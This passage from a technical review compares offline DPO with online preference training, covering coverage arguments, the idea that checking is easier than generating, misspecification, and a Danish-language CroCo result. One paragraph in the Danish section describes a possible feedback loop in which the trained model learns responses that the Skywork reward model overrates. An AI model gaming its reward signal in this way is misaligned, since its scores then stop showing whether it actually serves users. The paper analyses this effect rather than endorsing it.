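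Song and colleagues illustrate the danger with a stricter version of the three-response example from the programming section, in which DPO learns a nearly correct reward. In a simplified version of the proof, the reward is too low by $\delta$ for both responses in the data. Each then gets its ideal probability multiplied by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the remaining probability goes to the third response, which the reference model never writes. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to that response, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

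A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage holds, but with an enormous $C$. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 would need $C$ to be at least $10^{100}$, which makes DPO's guarantee worthless. The online guarantee can also be very weak. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence can reach 20, and Song and colleagues estimate that a response with a final probability of 0.5 could then have become about $10^{17}$ times as likely. The theorem shows which method needs better data coverage, but gives little indication of the size of the gap. It also requires bounded rewards, because online training would fail too if the reward model could give an unseen response an unlimited score.

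Moving probability to responses outside the data can even be useful. In another example from the same paper, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of the features. With weights of (1, 1), each response has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer the second response to the first may shift weight to the second feature. Weights of (0, 2), for instance, give probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, so both responses in the data become less likely and the unseen third becomes more likely. That is an improvement if the third response is the best. On CodeContests, DPO's outputs were often meaningless snippets, so the probability evidently moved to worse responses.

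To test the KL part of their argument, Song and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that uses fresh responses but no new labels. They call the method HyPO. The summarization win rates are averages over three runs:

| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 1.4B model: win rate, KL | 42.2%, 44.9 | 46.4%, 27.1 |
| Summarization, 2.8B model: win rate, KL | 44.4%, 69.0 | 50.5%, 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
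| Llama 3 8B Instruct: GSM8K | 73.6% | 73.8% |

Fresh responses helped on summarization even without being scored, but HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling the KL divergence probably explains only part of the online advantage. The AlpacaEval difference is smaller than a paired test could reliably detect, and the GSM8K difference is three problems. Both Llama models trained only on UltraFeedback, with only their last four layers updated, so the GSM8K scores do not show whether training on mathematics would benefit from fresh responses.

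The DeepMind shuffling test does not refute this form of the coverage argument. Online IPO applies its loss to responses the current model has just generated, so it limits $h$ on responses the model is currently likely to produce. Training on the same responses in shuffled order lacks this control.

### Checking an answer and producing one

A reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it cannot contain preference information that the pairs lack, and sampling from the language model adds none. It is therefore not obvious why a reward model should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs reach the same solution if optimization is exact and the language model and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards.

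They think the practical difference comes from how many examples each route needs. A reward model only has to recognize a good response, whereas a model trained with DPO has to learn to write one from the same pairs. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, and neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, online training only has to search among models that score well under that rule.

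The experiments used Pythia models on summarization and the DPO loss in every run. Two findings suggest that recognizing a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model. A reward model also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data.

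Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks where the online advantage should disappear. In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, so writing one was hardly more complex than judging it. Another round of training on fresh responses raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In a second experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. A perfect checker would have to encode that summary, and a model that encoded it could output it. Another round of training on fresh responses gave no improvement. The model had not reached a ceiling, because a second epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

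These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and stale responses matter less. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had to predict the overlap without seeing the reference summary. It may have been too inaccurate to help, which the reward explanation would also predict. Reporting the reward model's accuracy in both experiments would help. A stronger test would keep that accuracy fixed and vary only summary length.

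The size of the normal gap also needs careful interpretation, because part of the gap cannot depend on updating the responses during training. What Swamy and colleagues call online DPO appears to be a single round. A model writes 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. The version in which the starting model writes the responses counts as offline training on the scale Lanchantin and colleagues use, yet it beat DPO on the original pairs by 10 to 12 points, whether training used all the preference data or only a fraction.

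A likely cause of the gap is that the original pairs came from many different models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the starting model, labeled by GPT-4o, the two methods performed about equally. A further round with responses from the DPO-trained model still raised the win rate. The results suggest that matching the data to the starting model helps, and that updating the data later has a separate benefit.

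Tripling the number of prompts for the fresh responses barely helped, so having more responses is not a good explanation for the gap. The explanation based on checking also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited preference data. The steady lead of 10 to 12 points doesn't support that prediction, but the dataset may have been far too small to test it.

The account explains the DeepMind shuffling test less well. The online run's preference model had labelled the saved responses, so the offline model could learn from the same judgements on the same pairs. It still did much worse than the online model on most datasets. An easily learned checker was therefore not enough, and the model also had to apply it to recent responses.

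For mathematics, a program already checks the answer, so there may be no reward model to learn. Swamy and colleagues argue that their reasoning still applies in this case, and that the gap should grow on tasks requiring long plans. The evidence is mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger online gain on chat than on mathematics. Among the web research agents, an online stage helped one model a great deal but did not help another.

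### When the reward model or the language model falls short

Real models may be unable to represent the true reward or the best possible behavior, a problem called misspecification. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then trains online on its scores. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so only the limits of the models can separate the methods:

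| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best behavior | Equal | DPO equal or better |
| Language model cannot | Two-stage training equal or better | Either can be better |

DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too limited, because it never uses one. When only the language model is too limited, two-stage training can still learn the right reward and then find the highest-reward model available. DPO instead finds the model whose implicit reward best fits the annotators' choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

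Fresh responses do not always fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the optimal policy. There, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make its updates follow the true objective. If both models are limited in this way and can represent the same set of rewards, offline DPO and two-stage training perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. In this theory, annotators label the new responses, but most experiments described so far use a reward model instead, so their online DPO can inherit its mistakes.

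Shi and colleagues find another advantage for two-stage training when data is limited. Their result gives some mathematical support to the idea that rewards are easier to learn. Suppose the reward could depend on $d$ features but really depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$ in their example, while a reward model fitted using only a few features can achieve about $k\log d/n$. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, these errors are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. The second figure assumes an ideal search over features. A more practical method has a bound of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.03.

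The theory allows either method to win, which fits the mixed results. But it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can say whether an 8-billion-parameter model can represent the best possible answers to chat prompts. To test whether reward misspecification matters, a researcher could hold the language model and the human labels constant and train reward models of increasing size. If it does matter, DPO should lead when the reward model is small and lose that lead as the reward model grows.

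### An offline lead on Danish tasks

*CroCo* contains the clearest reversal of the usual ranking. It compares offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, with the same Skywork reward model scoring the responses. The 0.6-point offline gain mentioned at the start is an average over Danish tasks. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more during training.

The researchers attribute the gap to a feedback loop in online training. The reward model, Skywork, is separate from the model being trained, so the trained model can keep finding responses that Skywork overrates, and each update makes them more common. In offline training, Skywork scores a fixed set of responses once, so the trained model cannot exploit Skywork's errors with new responses. Shi and colleagues' result about weak reward models does not apply directly here, because Skywork labeled the data for both methods.

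Using a separate reward model cannot by itself explain the failure, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and found large online gains on chat. Bhaskar and colleagues also got large gains from GRPO runs with Skywork. Skywork was trained on English preference data, so it may be less reliable in Danish, but that alone would not prove a feedback loop. If there was one, Skywork's scores should have kept rising during online training while the Danish scores stayed flat.

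The metric is at least as plausible an explanation. The seven Danish datasets test grammar, inference, word meanings, reading, idioms and knowledge of Danish society, and score answers by accuracy or F1. Online training used Skywork to reward open-ended responses, so it could have improved those responses without changing the scores on these tests. The researchers used LLM judges to compare the offline model's open-ended answers with the starting model's. Running the same comparison on the online model would be a simple way to test this explanation.

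The online version also had weaker training pairs. It sampled 16 responses per prompt, while the offline data came from 64. If the reward scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16.

The difference is also small. In the main experiment, offline DPO on Danish data gained 1.0 points on the same tasks, so two offline results differ by about 0.4 points, while the gap between offline and online was 0.4 to 0.8 points. The researchers call the comparison suggestive because it covers only one language and one online method.

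*CroCo* also tested the effect of the response source by training EuroLLM-9B on answers from another model, aya-3B. With multilingual training, the average gain over seven languages was about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for EuroLLM-9B's own answers. In Danish, however, aya-3B's answers gave the larger gain, 1.7 points against 1.1. These results only weakly support the researchers' claim that the gains require on-policy data.

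### The predictions and the cases

No explanation accounts for every result, and some results fit several:

| Explanation | Results it explains | Results against it | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data lack useful responses | DPO's collapse on CodeContests; better safety once DPO trained on the model's own answers | ThinkSafe beat GRPO on Qwen3-8B with data sampled before training | Replay an online mathematics run's responses in order and shuffled |
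| Checking is easier than producing | No clear online gain on two-word summaries or ROUGE-L | Larger online gain on chat than on mathematics; offline training lagged even with the online run's labels | Vary answer length while keeping reward accuracy fixed |
| Online methods had better rewards or tuning | PPO overtook iterative DPO on APPS only after tuning; a larger reward model improved PPO's GSM8K score | Online IPO led although only offline IPO had a sweep of settings | Give both methods equal tuning and reward models of several known accuracies |
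| The metric hides or creates the gap | GRPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost on IFEval with the same models | Online DPO also led on mathematics, where a program checked the answers | Score the same saved responses with judges, programs and blind human votes |

The ThinkSafe result is weaker evidence against the missing-response explanation than it looks. GRPO often failed to sample any safe answer, so here the online data were the ones missing useful responses. The explanation still works if it applies to any data that lack useful responses, whether offline or online, but then it no longer predicts that online training will do better.

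The larger gain on chat also does not rule out the explanation based on checking, because offline DPO achieved a broadly similar share of the improvement from online training on both tasks.

Replaying saved responses would be especially useful on mathematics, because the same program could label every response, so differences in reward quality could not explain the result. A researcher could train one model online with DPO, save every pair, and train a second model from the same starting point on those pairs in random order. A third model could be trained on pairs sampled only from the starting model. If the second model matched the online one, a fixed dataset with the right responses would be enough. If the second did no better than the third, the benefit would have to come from training on each response while it was recent.
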